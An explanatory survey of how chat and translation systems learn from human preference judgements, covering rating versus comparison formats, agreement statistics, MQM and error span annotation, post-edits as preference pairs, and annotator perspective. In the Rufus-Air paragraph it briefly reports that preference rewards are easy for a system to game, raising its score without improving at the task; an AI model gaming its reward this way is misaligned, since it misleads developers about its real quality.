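# Learning what users prefer in dialogue and translation systems

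## What a preference judgement is and how systems came to learn from it

Developers train chat assistants and translation systems partly on people's judgements of what those systems write. Usually, a person rates an answer, for example four stars out of five, or picks the better of two answers. Developers collect thousands of these judgements, fit a statistical model that predicts them, and then adjust the system so that it writes more of what people liked. This procedure is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

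Suppose someone asks a chat assistant when the Berlin Wall fell. The question is the input, and the assistant's reply is an output. One possible output is "On 9 November 1989." Another gives the same date, followed by four paragraphs about the building of the wall in 1961, the protests in Leipzig and German reunification. The person who asked because they needed the date is a user. An annotator is someone the developer recruits to judge such answers. The annotator might give each answer a score from one to five, called a rating, or read both and pick the better one, which is called a pairwise comparison.

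Translation works the same way, except that most people who need a translation cannot check it against the original, whereas the person who asked about the Berlin Wall can at least look up the date. In *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning*, Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler (2018) asked students fluent in German and English to compare pairs of machine translations. In one German sentence, the speaker calls herself a "PatientInnenanwältin", an advocate for patients, and jokes that she is sometimes an impatient one. The first translation had "a patient woman" here, and the second had "the patient's lawyer". Anyone who reads German can see that the first has lost the meaning. A reader with only English cannot, and "patient" followed by "impatient" even looks like deliberate wordplay.

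Developers fit a preference model to judgements like these. The model takes a system's input and output and returns a number, and the fitting raises that number for outputs that people preferred. When developers use the number to train a system, they call the model a reward model.

### Three meanings of "preference"

The word "preference" can mean what a user wants for their own purpose, what an annotator chooses under written guidelines, or a judgement of quality that should hold for everyone. The two Berlin Wall answers show the difference. The user, who was writing a photo caption, would take the short answer. An annotator whose guidelines favour the more informative of two accurate answers would pick the long one, regardless of which he wanted for himself. A judge of factual accuracy would call it a tie, since both answers give the right date and contain no errors. Of these three judgements,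 a preference dataset (a collection of inputs, outputs and human judgements) normally holds only the annotator's.

Problems such as overlong answers arise when developers treat that verdict as the user's. In *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), NVIDIA's engineers correct their preference scores for length and add a bonus for concise answers that are also good. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports answers "lengthier and more detailed than is desirable" in some conversations about harm reduction. Preference training is only one possible cause of such length, but developers can correct for it in the score itself.

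Judgements of general quality matter more in translation, because a translation has to be faithful to the original. The user's purpose still matters, since a rough translation is enough for someone who wants the gist of a message but would be useless in a contract.

### From judgements to a trained system

The textbook sequence, as *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) describes it, begins with a language model already trained on example answers to follow instructions. People compare pairs of the model's responses, and developers fit a reward model to these comparisons. They usually make the Bradley-Terry assumption that the chance of preferring one response to another depends only on the difference between their scores. The language model then writes new responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm changes the language model's weights to make high-scoring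 responses more likely. Developers can repeat the cycle by collecting comparisons of the updated model's responses and refitting the reward model, which is useful because the new responses may be quite unlike the ones people originally judged.

The classic algorithm for the reinforcement learning step is proximal policy optimisation, or PPO. A simpler method raises the probability of each answer in proportion to its reward, but it can use each batch of answers for only one update, and one large step on a noisy estimate can ruin the model. PPO limits how far each update moves the model, which also lets developers reuse a batch.

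The main reason to fit a reward model, rather than train on the judgements themselves, is that people can't supply enough judgements. Kreutzer and colleagues point out that people can rate only a tiny number of translations in a reasonable time, while ordinary translation training uses millions of sentences. A fitted model can score any number of new translations. However, the system then trains on predictions of human judgements, and where those predictions are wrong, it learns those errors too.

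Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the best-known form of preference optimisation, updates the system on pairs of preferred and rejected responses. *Large Language Models* (2026), an overview for engineers, notes that this removes the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning loop. In DPO's basic form, the system learns from pairs already in the dataset instead of writing new answers during training and receiving scores for them. This is simpler and takes less computation, but the pairs will not include mistakes that the system makes only after training has changed it. Developers also have no standalone reward model to reuse on another system.

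### Measuring agreement

Learning from preference judgements assumes that annotators' choices are consistent enough to predict. The obvious check is to give two annotators the same items and count how often they agree. The raw percentage is misleading, though, because two people tossing coins would also agree half the time. The most familiar agreement coefficient that corrects for this, Cohen's kappa, subtracts the agreement expected by chance from the observed agreement, then divides by the largest value that difference could take.

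Say two annotators each pick the first of two answers half the time and agree on 70% of items. If they chose independently, both would pick the first answer on 25% of items and both the second on another 25%, so chance agreement is 0.5. Then

kappa = (0.7 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.4.

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. If both annotators pick the first answer 80% of the time, perhaps because they skim the second, chance agreement rises to 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, and an observed agreement of 70% gives a kappa of only about 0.06.

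Krippendorff's alpha rests on the same idea but can handle more than two annotators, missing data, and scales on which four against five is a smaller disagreement than one against five. Kreutzer and colleagues found an alpha of about 0.23 between annotators, both for five-point ratings and for pairwise comparisons. Researchers also show an annotator the same item twice to measure how consistent that person's judgements are. A high coefficient does not make the judgements right, since two annotators may agree because they both favour long answers.

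Papers in this literature also often use BLEU and rank correlation. BLEU scores a machine translation by how many of its short word sequences also appear in a human reference translation, with a penalty for output that is too short. Rank correlation measures how closely two orderings of the same items match, from 1 for identical orderings to −1 for reversed ones.

### Translation and dialogue, 2016 to 2022

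Translation researchers wanted systems to learn from judgements because standard training compares a system's output with translations that people have written, and professional translators are expensive. A bilingual reader can rate a translation much faster than produce one.

*Bandit Structured Prediction for Learning from Partial Feedback in Statistical Machine Translation* (Sokolov, Riezler and Urvoy, 2016) presented a way for a translation system to learn when its only feedback is a score for the one translation it chose. The term "bandit" comes from slot machines, where a player learns what the chosen lever paid but nothing about the others. The experiment simulated user feedback without human raters, by computing each translation's BLEU score against a reference hidden from the learning algorithm and giving the algorithm only that score. The system improved, and did about as well as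 methods with more informative feedback. *Bandit Structured Prediction for Neural Sequence-to-Sequence Learning* (2017) applied the approach to the neural networks that were then replacing older translation systems.

The problem is difficult because a sentence has so many possible translations and the algorithm can try only one. *Reinforcement Learning for Bandit Neural Machine Translation with Simulated Human Feedback* (Nguyen, Daumé and Boyd-Graber, 2017) gives a figure of roughly 10^94 possible outputs for a sentence of twenty words and a vocabulary of 50,000. The researchers also objected that people, unlike BLEU, use coarse scales, differ from one another, and may be harsh or generous across the board. They therefore distorted BLEU scores in each of these ways. They based the amount of variation on crowd workers' judgements of 7,200 sentences, in which a translation with an average of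 50 out of 100 could easily receive anything from 20 to 80. With realistic noise, their system's final accuracy was not significantly below that of the noise-free case. This is good evidence that learning can survive noisy scores, but weaker evidence about human feedback, because the scores were still based on BLEU. The following year, Kreutzer and colleagues used human judgements and gained more than one BLEU point from ratings of just 800 translations.

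Preference learning for dialogue systems began with tasks that did not involve language. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Paul Christiano and colleagues had people compare short clips of simulated robots and Atari games, fitted a reward function to their choices, and trained an agent to maximize it. OpenAI applied the method to text summaries and then, in 2022, to InstructGPT, a general instruction-following model. Annotators wrote example answers and ranked the model's outputs, and training followed the sequence above. This training lowered the model's scores on some standard benchmarks. *Large Language Models* reports that mixing ordinary pretraining updates into the preference training reversed part of this drop without lowering annotators' preference for the results. It also lists the narrow pool of annotators among the method's limitations.

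*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, by Yuntao Bai and colleagues, describes an assistant that Anthropic trained the same year using open-ended conversations. Annotators talked with the model and compared two replies at each turn. Anthropic collected separate comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness, and updated its models with new data roughly every week.

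By then both lines of research fitted a reward model to human judgements, but they had started from different assumptions about the person judging. Translation researchers assumed a user who sees one translation and will not rate alternatives. Dialogue developers paid people to compare several answers side by side.

### Human preference data in 2025 and 2026

Models now learn from two other sources of reward besides human preferences. One is an automatic check, in which a program runs the code a model wrote or compares its answer to a mathematics problem with the known result. The other is a second AI model that grades answers, often against a written list of criteria, or rubric. According to *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026), reinforcement learning on these rewards is "now a standard stage of post-training". In that study, researchers trained an NVIDIA model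 on five sets of tasks from the data vendor Surge AI, and one set raised its score on a software engineering test from 86.9% to 92.1%. In work like this, human experts build tasks instead of choosing between answers.

In *Rufus-Air*, Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) describe training Amazon's model of that name in eight stages, with reasoning and coding near the beginning and RLHF at the end. They put RLHF last because preference scores on open-ended tasks are the easiest rewards to game, meaning that a system can raise its score without getting better at the task, and a late stage leaves less time for that. The RLHF stage raised the model's win rate on hard prompts in Arena-Hard, a test judged by a language model, from 83.1% to 89.1%. In creative writing the rate rose from 38.6% to 53.0%, below the 60.3% that the original developer's own release of the model reached. Chang and colleagues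 commissioned no new human annotation.

DeepSeek reports in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) that it dropped the conventional reward model, which returns a single number and needs extensive human annotation. For tasks that a program cannot check, the system being trained judges answers itself using rubrics, and the developers train it to judge and to write together. DeepSeek claims that this method performs better and needs "only a minimal set of diverse human annotations". The system could favour answers that resemble its own writing, so the claim needs testing against the judgements of people outside the company.

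Anthropic still uses human annotators. In November 2025 it listed reinforcement learning from both human and AI feedback among the techniques behind Claude Opus 4.5. Its *Training Data Summary* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists preference data from the reinforcement learning stage, which could mean human judgements, AI judgements or both. In the September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic still describes paid workers who help through "preference selection", while it defines the aim of post-training as behaviour in line with its constitution, which sets out the values it wants the model to have. Its account of the training process and the workers gives no figure for how much of the training depends on their choices.

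For *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), NVIDIA trained a judge model on HelpSteer3, a collection of human preference judgements, along with part of a public set of comparisons by visitors to the Arena website and some synthetic safety data. It chose a judge that reasons in writing before it scores, arguing that such judges generalise better than Bradley-Terry models and are harder to game. NVIDIA used the same data for *Nemotron-Cascade 2*. One person's choice between two answers can therefore influence several models, because a judge trained on that choice scores answers the person never saw.

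## Ratings, comparisons, corrections and error marks

Developers can ask for a judgement in several ways, and each gives them different information. A sentence from the study by Kreutzer and colleagues can illustrate them all. A German speaker describes telling a computer to take the 10% of sequences that came closest to the speaker's specifications. The machine translation reads "take the 10 percent of the sequences that have come to my prescription". It omits "closest" and mistranslates "specifications" as "prescription".

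An annotator might rate this translation two out of five. The number describes the translation on its own, so developers can average ratings, set a minimum standard or look for the sentences that a system handles worst. It does not show which error lowered the rating. It also depends on how the annotator uses the scale, since a more lenient person with the same opinion might give a three. Ratings can also hide small differences, because two translations can both get a four even if anyone who read them together would prefer one.

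Suppose another system's translation includes "closest" but still has "prescription". In a pairwise comparison, the annotator would pick this second translation whether they were lenient or harsh. However, the comparison doesn't show how good the winner is. This one contains a serious error, but the annotator would make the same choice if it were perfect.

If a comparison form has no option for a tie, annotators who have no preference must pick an output anyway, and the dataset then contains preferences that nobody had. A tie can mean that both outputs are good or that both are useless. Developers can also ask how strong the preference is. Song, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*, offered five choices: much better or better on either side, or about the same. This separates large differences, such as a lost meaning,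 from small ones, such as a misplaced comma, but it brings back one problem with ratings, which is that people differ in what they call "much better".

In a ranking, the annotator puts several outputs in order, as InstructGPT's annotators did. A ranking of n outputs contains n(n − 1)/2 comparisons, so ranking five outputs gives ten comparisons. These ten are not independent, because an annotator who misreads one output may get all four of its comparisons wrong. Like a single comparison, a ranking doesn't show whether any of the outputs is good, since the best of five bad answers still comes first.

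A post-edit is a corrected version of the system's output. It shows what the editor changed and gives developers a good translation to train on. It doesn't show how much each change mattered, since replacing one word can fix a serious error or merely suit the editor's taste.

An annotator who marks error spans highlights "prescription", calls it a serious error and notes that "closest" is missing. Developers learn where the translation fails and how badly, but less about its strengths, since an elegant translation and a merely correct one would both have no marks.

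A written reason can cover anything, including considerations the form's designers forgot. In the earlier example about the Berlin Wall, "I only wanted the date" would show that the annotator chose the short answer for its length and had no complaint about the accuracy of the long one. Reasons take time to write, and someone has to interpret them before anyone can count them. People may also give a reason that sounds good but was not why they made their choice.

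### Direct assessment, MQM and error span annotation

Much of the experience with these formats comes from WMT, the annual Conference on Machine Translation, which has people judge competing systems. Song and colleagues trace its methods back to 2006, when annotators separately rated fluency (how well a translation reads) and adequacy (how much of the meaning it conveys) on five-point scales. The next year, WMT switched to having annotators rank five translations, hoping they would agree more.

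In 2016 the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) adopted direct assessment, in which an annotator scores each translation from 0 to 100. According to Song and colleagues, the results are reliable when each item receives 15 or more judgements. The method worked less well as translation systems improved, and it wrongly ranked high-quality human translations below machine output.

WMT began using Multidimensional Quality Metrics, or MQM, in 2021. A professional translator marks each error and assigns it a category, such as accuracy, fluency or terminology, and a severity. A major error significantly changes the meaning, while a minor error is noticeable but does not. A formula turns the marks into a score, so the translator doesn't have to choose a number.

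MQM annotation takes skill and time. For one test set in *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026), professional annotators could mark spans in the translation, the original or both, so they could point to source words that the translation had dropped. Two people independently annotated each sample. One reason to do this is that even experts disagree about where an error begins and ends, its category and its severity.

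In 2024, WMT introduced a shorter procedure called error span annotation, or ESA. Annotators mark errors and their severity, then give the whole passage a score from 0 to 100. They don't categorise the errors, so organisers no longer need to teach them a long list of error types. ESA's designers found it faster and cheaper than MQM. Song and colleagues caution that the overall score may make the results more subjective, because it is chosen by the annotator rather than calculated by a formula.

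The two ways of scoring can give quite different results. For automatic systems that only mark errors, WMT (2026) deducts 10 points from 100 for each major error and 2.5 for each minor one, so two major errors would leave a score of 80. An ESA annotator who thinks the same two errors destroy the point of a short sentence could give it 30.

In 2025, professional annotators used ESA for 14 language pairs and MQM for the other two. For 2026, WMT announced "contrastive ESA". In contrastive evaluation, annotators normally see several translations of the same passage together, but the WMT task description left the exact protocol to be specified later. The organisers promised that annotators would have the whole document as context and that nearly all competing systems would receive human judgements. To make this feasible, they planned to collect progressively fewer judgements of the weaker systems.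 The conference is at the end of October 2026. *Pearmut* (2026), a paper on the annotation tool that WMT chose, cites the forthcoming results under the title "Contrastive Dynamic Human Evaluation at Scale".

### Whether comparing is more reliable than rating

The idea that people judge two things more reliably side by side than one at a time goes back to the psychologist L. L. Thurstone in 1927. It is plausible because the second item gives the annotator something to compare the first with. Kreutzer and colleagues tested it in 2018 on 800 machine translations of sentences from TED talks. The translations came from two systems, one of them adapted to TED talks. Sixteen bilingual students rated the translations on a five-point scale, and 14 compared them in 400 pairs, with "no preference" as an option. None saw a reference translation.

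The researchers repeated 100 of the pairs, or 200 individual translations, to see whether people would judge them the same way again. They also asked people to rate how easy the task was, from 1 (very difficult) to 10 (very easy). They then fitted a reward model to each kind of judgement and used each model to train a translation system that started with a BLEU score of 27.0.

| Measure | Ratings | Standardised ratings | Comparisons |
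|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement between annotators (alpha) | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| Annotators' agreement with themselves (alpha) | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.51 |
| Average ease, out of 10 | 4.8 | not applicable | 5.7 |
| BLEU after training | not tested | 28.1 | 27.8 |

People found comparisons slightly easier than ratings and repeated their own choices more often when comparing, but they did not agree with one another noticeably more. The students who gave ratings had trouble weighing different types of error and judging long sentences with few but important errors. Those who compared pairs struggled when the two translations were similar or similarly bad.

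Standardising the ratings raised agreement from 0.23 to 0.28. To do this, the researchers subtracted each annotator's average from that person's ratings and divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely the ratings spread:

standardised rating = (rating − annotator's average) / annotator's standard deviation.

If one person rates three translations 5, 4 and 3, and another rates them 3, 2 and 1, standardising each person's ratings turns both sets into 1.22, 0 and −1.22. The two people differed only in harshness. This correction assumes that annotators saw material of similar quality. Someone who happened to receive the worst translations would also have a low average, and standardising would wrongly remove a real difference in quality.

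Comparisons have no equivalent correction. Both of these annotators would have preferred the first translation to the second and the second to the third, so their harshness doesn't affect their comparisons. The remaining biases affect which translation an annotator prefers. If one annotator always favours fluent wording and another favours accuracy, subtracting an average will not remove their disagreement.

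The results also depended on how the researchers cleaned the data. When they kept only the more self-consistent annotators, agreement rose to 0.51 among the eight who rated and 0.39 among the five who compared. When they instead removed the most disputed items, while keeping at least 70% of all items, agreement was slightly higher for comparisons (0.35) than for ratings (0.32).

The higher BLEU score for ratings does not show that people rate more reliably than they compare, because almost the same gap appeared without human annotators. When the researchers replaced the human judgements with scores computed from reference translations, the system reached 28.2 with simulated ratings and 27.8 with simulated comparisons. The gap probably comes from the information that comparisons discard or from the way the reward models were fitted.

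With 16 and 14 people, the study could easily have missed a real difference, so it can't establish that the two formats are equally reliable. The difference in self-consistency was not statistically significant (p = 0.16). A gap at least this large would appear about one time in six if the formats did not differ. The researchers also chose pairs of similar length that differed clearly on an automatic quality measure, which may have made comparing easier than usual. They computed alpha on an interval scale for ratings and an ordinal one for comparisons, so the two values are only roughly comparable.

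Song and colleagues ran a later test with professional translators and better systems. They used news translations from the 2023 WMT competition, with 377 segments (each one or more sentences) from Chinese into English and 104 from English into German. The same three people judged each translation in three ways: MQM on one translation at a time, MQM on two side by side, and a plain choice between two with the five options described above. They deliberately paired systems of similar quality.

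For German, alpha was 0.23 with ordinary MQM, 0.24 with the plain choice and 0.36 with side-by-side MQM. For Chinese, the values were 0.22, 0.24 and 0.25. Song and colleagues report higher agreement for both side-by-side methods, but acknowledge as a limitation that the increase is not significant for expert annotators. The plain choice barely raised agreement. The only noticeable rise was for German with side-by-side MQM, in which annotators both compared the translations and marked their errors.

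Seeing both translations had a much larger effect on consistency. When the same error occurred in two translations from Chinese, ordinary MQM annotators marked the same words in both only 27% of the time, compared with 68% when they saw the translations side by side. For German, the figure rose from 45% to 79%. Some of this gain is to be expected, because an annotator who has just marked an error can see it again in the next column. But consistency also improved between translations that annotators had not seen together, from 27% to 47% for Chinese and from 46% to 64% for German. The researchers suggest that side-by-side work sharpened the annotators' standards. Another year of practice may also have helped, since the ordinary MQM data dated from 2023 and the rest from 2024.

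Inconsistent marking creates false differences. If an annotator notices an error in one translation but misses the same error in the other, two equally good translations receive different scores. Ordinary MQM produced ties in only about 7% of cases. Side-by-side MQM produced ties in 17% of cases for Chinese and 12% for German, and the plain choice produced ties in 19% and 16%.

All three methods ranked the Chinese-to-English systems identically. For German, the plain choice reversed the order of one pair of systems, but the difference between them was not significant. Song and colleagues conclude that a plain choice is too coarse to detect subtle differences. Their Chinese results support this less clearly, because the plain choice found significant differences within two pairs of systems (p < 0.001 for both) where ordinary MQM did not (p = 0.28 and 0.21).

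These experiments support showing annotators two outputs when the aim is to judge both by the same standard. They do not show that choosing between two outputs is more reliable than any judgement of one, or that the benefit extends to dialogue. Chat answers are often longer than translated segments and can differ in what they include as well as how well they express it. Song and colleagues found that annotators who saw outputs side by side agreed most on the shortest segments, so any benefit could shrink with long answers.

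### What a correction implies

Translators often correct machine output before a company publishes it, and the company usually keeps only the corrected text. Berger, Exel and colleagues (2024), in *Post-edits Are Preferences Too*, argue that the original and the correction together form a preference pair. In an ordinary comparison, an annotator chooses between two existing outputs. A post-editor starts with one output and writes a second that is meant to be better, so there is no need to ask which one the post-editor prefers.

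Berger and colleagues also motivate their method by citing Kreutzer and colleagues for the claim that comparisons are less reliable than ratings. This overstates the earlier result, because only standardised ratings had noticeably higher agreement than comparisons, and the difference was not statistically significant.

The case for using the discarded original is stronger. Berger and colleagues trained a language model on 7,000 English-to-German and 9,290 English-to-Russian examples. On the German data, training it only to imitate the post-edits also made it more likely to produce the faulty originals, because the two texts share most of their words. Preference optimisation widened the gap in probability between the two. Before training, the model gave the post-edit a higher probability than the original in 58% of German test cases. Imitation raised this to 62%, and imitation followed by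 preference optimisation to 70%.

Translation quality also improved, but by less. On one automatic measure, the German score rose from 97.0 with imitation alone to 97.6 with both steps, and the Russian score rose from 93.6 to 94.8. The researchers had used a smaller version of the same measure to decide when to stop training, which could have inflated these scores, but an independent automatic measure also improved. They did not ask people to judge the final translations.

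A post-edit does not always contain a preference. Editors left 57% of the Russian examples unchanged, and an unchanged translation gives no pair to learn from. The editor may have approved of it or may only have thought it good enough. A change shows only that the editor preferred the new version to that original, not how the new version compares with another system's translation.

This becomes a problem when a company replaces its translation system but has only corrections of the old one. Dhaipule, Kharbanda and colleagues (2026), in *StalePO*, call these "stale" preferences. A correction may follow the house style better than the new system's output but be worse in most other respects. Working at Amazon, the researchers used 24,220 English segments with post-edited Hindi translations and measured how many edits would turn each system's output into the post-edit, relative to the post-edit's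 length. The average was 0.43 for the old system and 0.52 for the new model, GPT-OSS 120B. The post-edit was closer to the old output in 55% of segments, closer to the new one in 24%, and equally close to both in the rest.

Dhaipule and colleagues infer that editors had kept much of the old wording. That is likely, but the measurement alone doesn't prove it, because a person translating from scratch might also have chosen words closer to the old system's. Comparing the outputs with independent human translations would distinguish between the two explanations.

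Training on such pairs can teach the new model to copy an inferior translation. Let r be the logarithm of an output's probability after training divided by its probability before, multiplied by a constant. For a preferred output w and a rejected output l, DPO minimises

−log σ(r_w − r_l),

where σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Only the difference matters. DPO can therefore raise the probability of both outputs, including a post-edit that is worse than what the model would have written on its own.

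StalePO tries to learn from the difference without imitating either text. In simplified form it minimises

σ(r_w) − σ(r_w − r_l) + λ × anchor.

The first term lowers the probability of the post-edit, and the second favours lowering the probability of the old output further. The anchor is a penalty, weighted by λ, that applies only when the model becomes less likely to produce the translation it wrote before training. In the full version, r also includes a measure of how far the model's predictions have shifted at each word, to keep the changes local.

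The researchers measured the share of translations that passed all seven of their quality checks, as judged by Claude Sonnet 4.5. On Hindi, imitating the post-edits raised this share by 1.8 percentage points, DPO lowered it by 0.4, and StalePO raised it by 14.9. Professional translators who checked 2,000 segments found a similar gain of 13.8 points. StalePO without the word-level measure still gained 7.4 points, although Dhaipule and colleagues describe all three parts of the method as jointly necessary. On Turkish, where they did not select the training examples for style, StalePO gained 4.6 points, and no human evaluation confirmed it.

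The same post-edits are misleading when used as reference translations. BLEU rose from 37.4 to 45.8 for the model that imitated them but fell to 36.4 for StalePO, the model that passed the most checks. For example, StalePO wrote the English word "enter" in Hindi script, as the company's style guide required, while the post-edits used the formal Hindi word *darj*. StalePO improved mostly in fluency and in following that style guide. The share of its translations that passed the accuracy check fell by 5.4 points according to the AI judge and 3.5 according to the translators.

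Other evaluations could have this problem. WMT describes the reference translations for its 2026 quality-scoring task as machine output that people have post-edited or that an automatic process has selected and reviewed. If the editors stayed close to the machine's wording, a measure that uses these references will favour systems that write like the one the editors started from.

### Cost, expertise and information

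A direct assessment takes little time, but 15 people may have to read the same translation before their average is reliable, so a method with cheap individual judgements can still be expensive overall. Song and colleagues estimate that plain comparisons cost about a third less than MQM. This makes them attractive for deciding which system is better, but not for finding out what to fix. Post-edits are expensive to commission, but almost free for a company that already corrects its translations before publishing them.

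For translation, all these formats work best with people who can read both languages. In dialogue, almost anyone can say which answer they like, but checking a medical or legal answer takes specialist knowledge, whether the person is rating it or correcting it in detail.

| Format | Cost | Expertise | Information gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating or direct assessment | Low per judgement, but may need many judgements per item | Enough to judge overall quality | Level of quality, without the reason for it |
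| Pairwise comparison | Moderate, with two outputs to read | Enough to tell the outputs apart | Which is better; also ties and strength if the form allows them |
| Ranking | Grows with the number of outputs | As for comparisons | Many linked comparisons from one task |
| Post-edit | High if commissioned, low if it already exists | Ability to write a good version | A corrected text and the location of each change |
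| Error span annotation | Lower than MQM | Ability to find errors and judge their severity | Location and severity of errors, plus an overall score |
| MQM | High | Professional translators who know the error categories | Location, severity and type of each error |
| Written reason | High, for both writing and interpretation | Ability to explain the judgement | Considerations that the form does not list |

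## Who judges, under what instructions, and between which responses

The preferences collected with a rating form can vary with who fills it in, what that person has been told to look for and which outputs they see. Developers decide all three before rating begins, so two datasets that use the same form can measure different things.

### Taking part and reading afterwards

Someone who has just talked to a chat assistant knows what they wanted from it and how its replies felt, while an outside annotator has only the transcript. In *How Stylistic Similarity Shapes Preferences in Dialogue Dataset*, Numaya, Moriya and colleagues (2025) compared these two perspectives using a dataset they call DUO. They had 39 crowd workers hold 314 conversations with GPT-4o or Llama 3.1 70B. In half of the conversations, the worker described an emotional experience and the system tried to respond with empathy.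 In the rest, the worker asked about a topic such as the piano. After about 20 messages, the worker gave ratings from one to five, including for how much they liked the conversation and how similar the system's speaking style was to their own.

The researchers then gave 96 of the conversations to outside annotators, three for each, who answered the same questions as if they had been the user. These annotators barely agreed with one another, with alpha ranging from −0.09 to 0.24 depending on the question and the type of conversation. On the question of how much they liked the conversation, alpha was 0.20 for emotional conversations and 0.11 for informational ones.

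The outsiders' average ratings were also only weakly related to the participants' own. The rank correlation between the two groups' ratings of how much they liked the conversation was 0.14 for emotional conversations and 0.35 for informational ones. For similarity of style, the correlations were −0.28 and 0.01, neither statistically significant. In one conversation about preparing a tax return, the system wrote things like "Ah, cutting it close, huh?" The participant gave it two out of five for similarity of style, while the outsiders gave it four, four and five. Numaya and colleagues suggest that the participant had started out more formally and felt obliged to adapt, whereas the outsiders noticed that the two styles had converged by the end.

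This explanation is plausible, but much of the gap could be noise. If three annotators hardly agree, their average can't closely match anything. A standard formula estimates the reliability of an average of three ratings from the reliability of one. Taking alpha as a rough measure of the latter, 0.20 gives

(3 × 0.20) / (1 + 2 × 0.20) ≈ 0.43.

Even with perfectly measured participant ratings, the highest correlation one could expect for emotional conversations is the square root of 0.43, or about 0.65. For informational conversations the limit is about 0.52, so the observed 0.35 is about two-thirds of what was possible. The observed 0.14 for emotional conversations is only about a fifth of its limit, which fits the idea that a transcript leaves out more of what matters in those conversations. But with about 50 conversations of each type, the difference between 0.14 and 0.35 could be due to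 chance. For style, where alpha was −0.07 and 0.09, the outsiders' ratings were too unreliable to show whether they saw something different from the participants.

Numaya and colleagues also found that participants who thought the system talked like them liked the conversation more, with correlations of 0.75 and 0.67. Each participant gave both ratings on the same questionnaire, so someone who enjoyed the conversation may have scored everything generously. The outsiders' style ratings, which don't have this problem, had no significant correlation with how much participants liked the conversation.

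A comparison of averages can hide this sort of disagreement. In *Same Words, Different Judgments*, Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly (2026) had outside annotators rate replies from PRISM, a dataset in which people rated models' replies in their own conversations. On a scale from 1 to 100, the average rating from outsiders who read the replies differed by only 0.4 points from the original participants' average. The outsiders were about as generous as the participants overall, but they could still have disagreed with them about almost every reply, because ratings above and below the participants' cancel out in an average.

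### Rubrics and personal opinion

Numaya and colleagues asked outside annotators to imagine being someone else. Under most annotation guidelines, annotators instead either judge against the developer's criteria or give their own opinion.

Instructions can affect which of the two answers about the Berlin Wall annotators prefer. OpenAI told InstructGPT annotators to judge whether an answer was helpful, truthful and harmless, and listed overlong or rambling answers as unhelpful, which favours the short answer. Annotators for HelpSteer, an earlier NVIDIA dataset than HelpSteer3, scored verbosity separately from helpfulness, so they could mark the long answer as wordy and still give it full marks for helpfulness. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026) describe Community Alignment, a dataset they collected at Meta. Its guidelines told annotators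 to "rely solely on your own opinion and personal preferences" and to ignore what the company might value, so an annotator who enjoys history could pick the long answer for that reason alone.

The order of the criteria matters too. OpenAI told InstructGPT's annotators to put helpfulness first when they labelled training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. If a user asked for a persuasive leaflet and the more persuasive version contained a false claim, an annotator following these instructions could choose that version when labelling training data but reject it in the final evaluation.

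A developer can mark an annotator's answer wrong under a rubric, but when annotators are asked for their opinion, the developer can check only whether they paid attention. Zhang and colleagues did this with test items in which one answer addressed the request and the others were about something else, such as a recipe or a Mediterranean cruise. Reviewers also graded annotators' written reasons for their choices, and the project removed more than 350 people who repeatedly failed its checks. Grading reasons is a less neutral test, because a person can have a real preference and explain it badly.

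These three projects used different prompts, answers and annotators, so their data can't show how often a change of instructions would change annotators' choices. Measuring that would require giving the same answers to similar groups of annotators under different instructions.

### Reading and listening

Broukhim and colleagues tested whether presentation affects people's ratings of replies. They took 100 conversations from PRISM, each with two possible replies, and converted the replies to speech. They randomly assigned people to read the replies or listen to them. After excluding people who failed an attention check, they had 94 participants and about nine ratings of each reply in each form.

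Readers and listeners gave the higher average rating to the same reply in only 53 of the 100 conversations, about what chance would produce. This doesn't establish that speech changes what people prefer, because groups this small often disagree even when the presentation is the same. On 30 of the prompts, the researchers also split each group into two random halves. The two halves of the readers picked the same winner 54% of the time, and the two halves of the listeners did so 56% of the time. The comparison is rough, because each half was smaller than a full group and ratings on these prompts were less reliable than usual.

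Better evidence comes from a statistical model of how much higher each person rated one reply than the other. Listening did not significantly change this difference on average. But the model fitted the data much better when the effect of listening could vary between prompts (p < 0.001), with a standard deviation of about 13 points on the 100-point scale. So speech helped one reply in some conversations and the other reply in others.

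The largest reversal came from a request for "an interesting fact about fishes". Readers preferred a reply with three facts to a reply with one, by 82 points to 48, while listeners preferred the single fact, by 91 to 58. One listener complained that the longer reply "went off course". In another conversation, one reply suggested something to watch and then continued with an invented exchange that nobody had asked for. Readers hardly minded, but listeners, who could not skip it, gave this reply 34 points and the other 75. The researchers picked these examples because they were extreme. Across all the conversations, both readers and listeners rated longer replies higher, and the advantage was about 40% larger in text (p = 0.045).

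Listeners also needed a smaller difference to choose a winner. When people chose one reply rather than a tie, their ratings of the two replies differed by an average of 42 points in text and 28 in speech. A developer who counts only gaps of, say, 35 points or more as preferences would therefore discard many of the listeners' choices.

The speech came from synthetic voices reading text that models had written for the screen. This matches how developers often build speech datasets, but replies written to be heard might produce different results. Broukhim and colleagues also tried three other voices on 30 prompts. With the most expressive one, the gap between ratings was closer to the gap for text, so flat delivery may explain part of the difference between speech and text.

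### What the candidate set leaves out

Annotators can choose only among the responses they are shown, however carefully developers select the annotators and write the instructions. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a user who writes, "I'm struggling with a loss." A religious person might want a reply that draws on their faith, while someone else might prefer a secular one. If every candidate is secular, the religious annotator must still pick one, and the dataset records the reply they minded least as the one they preferred.

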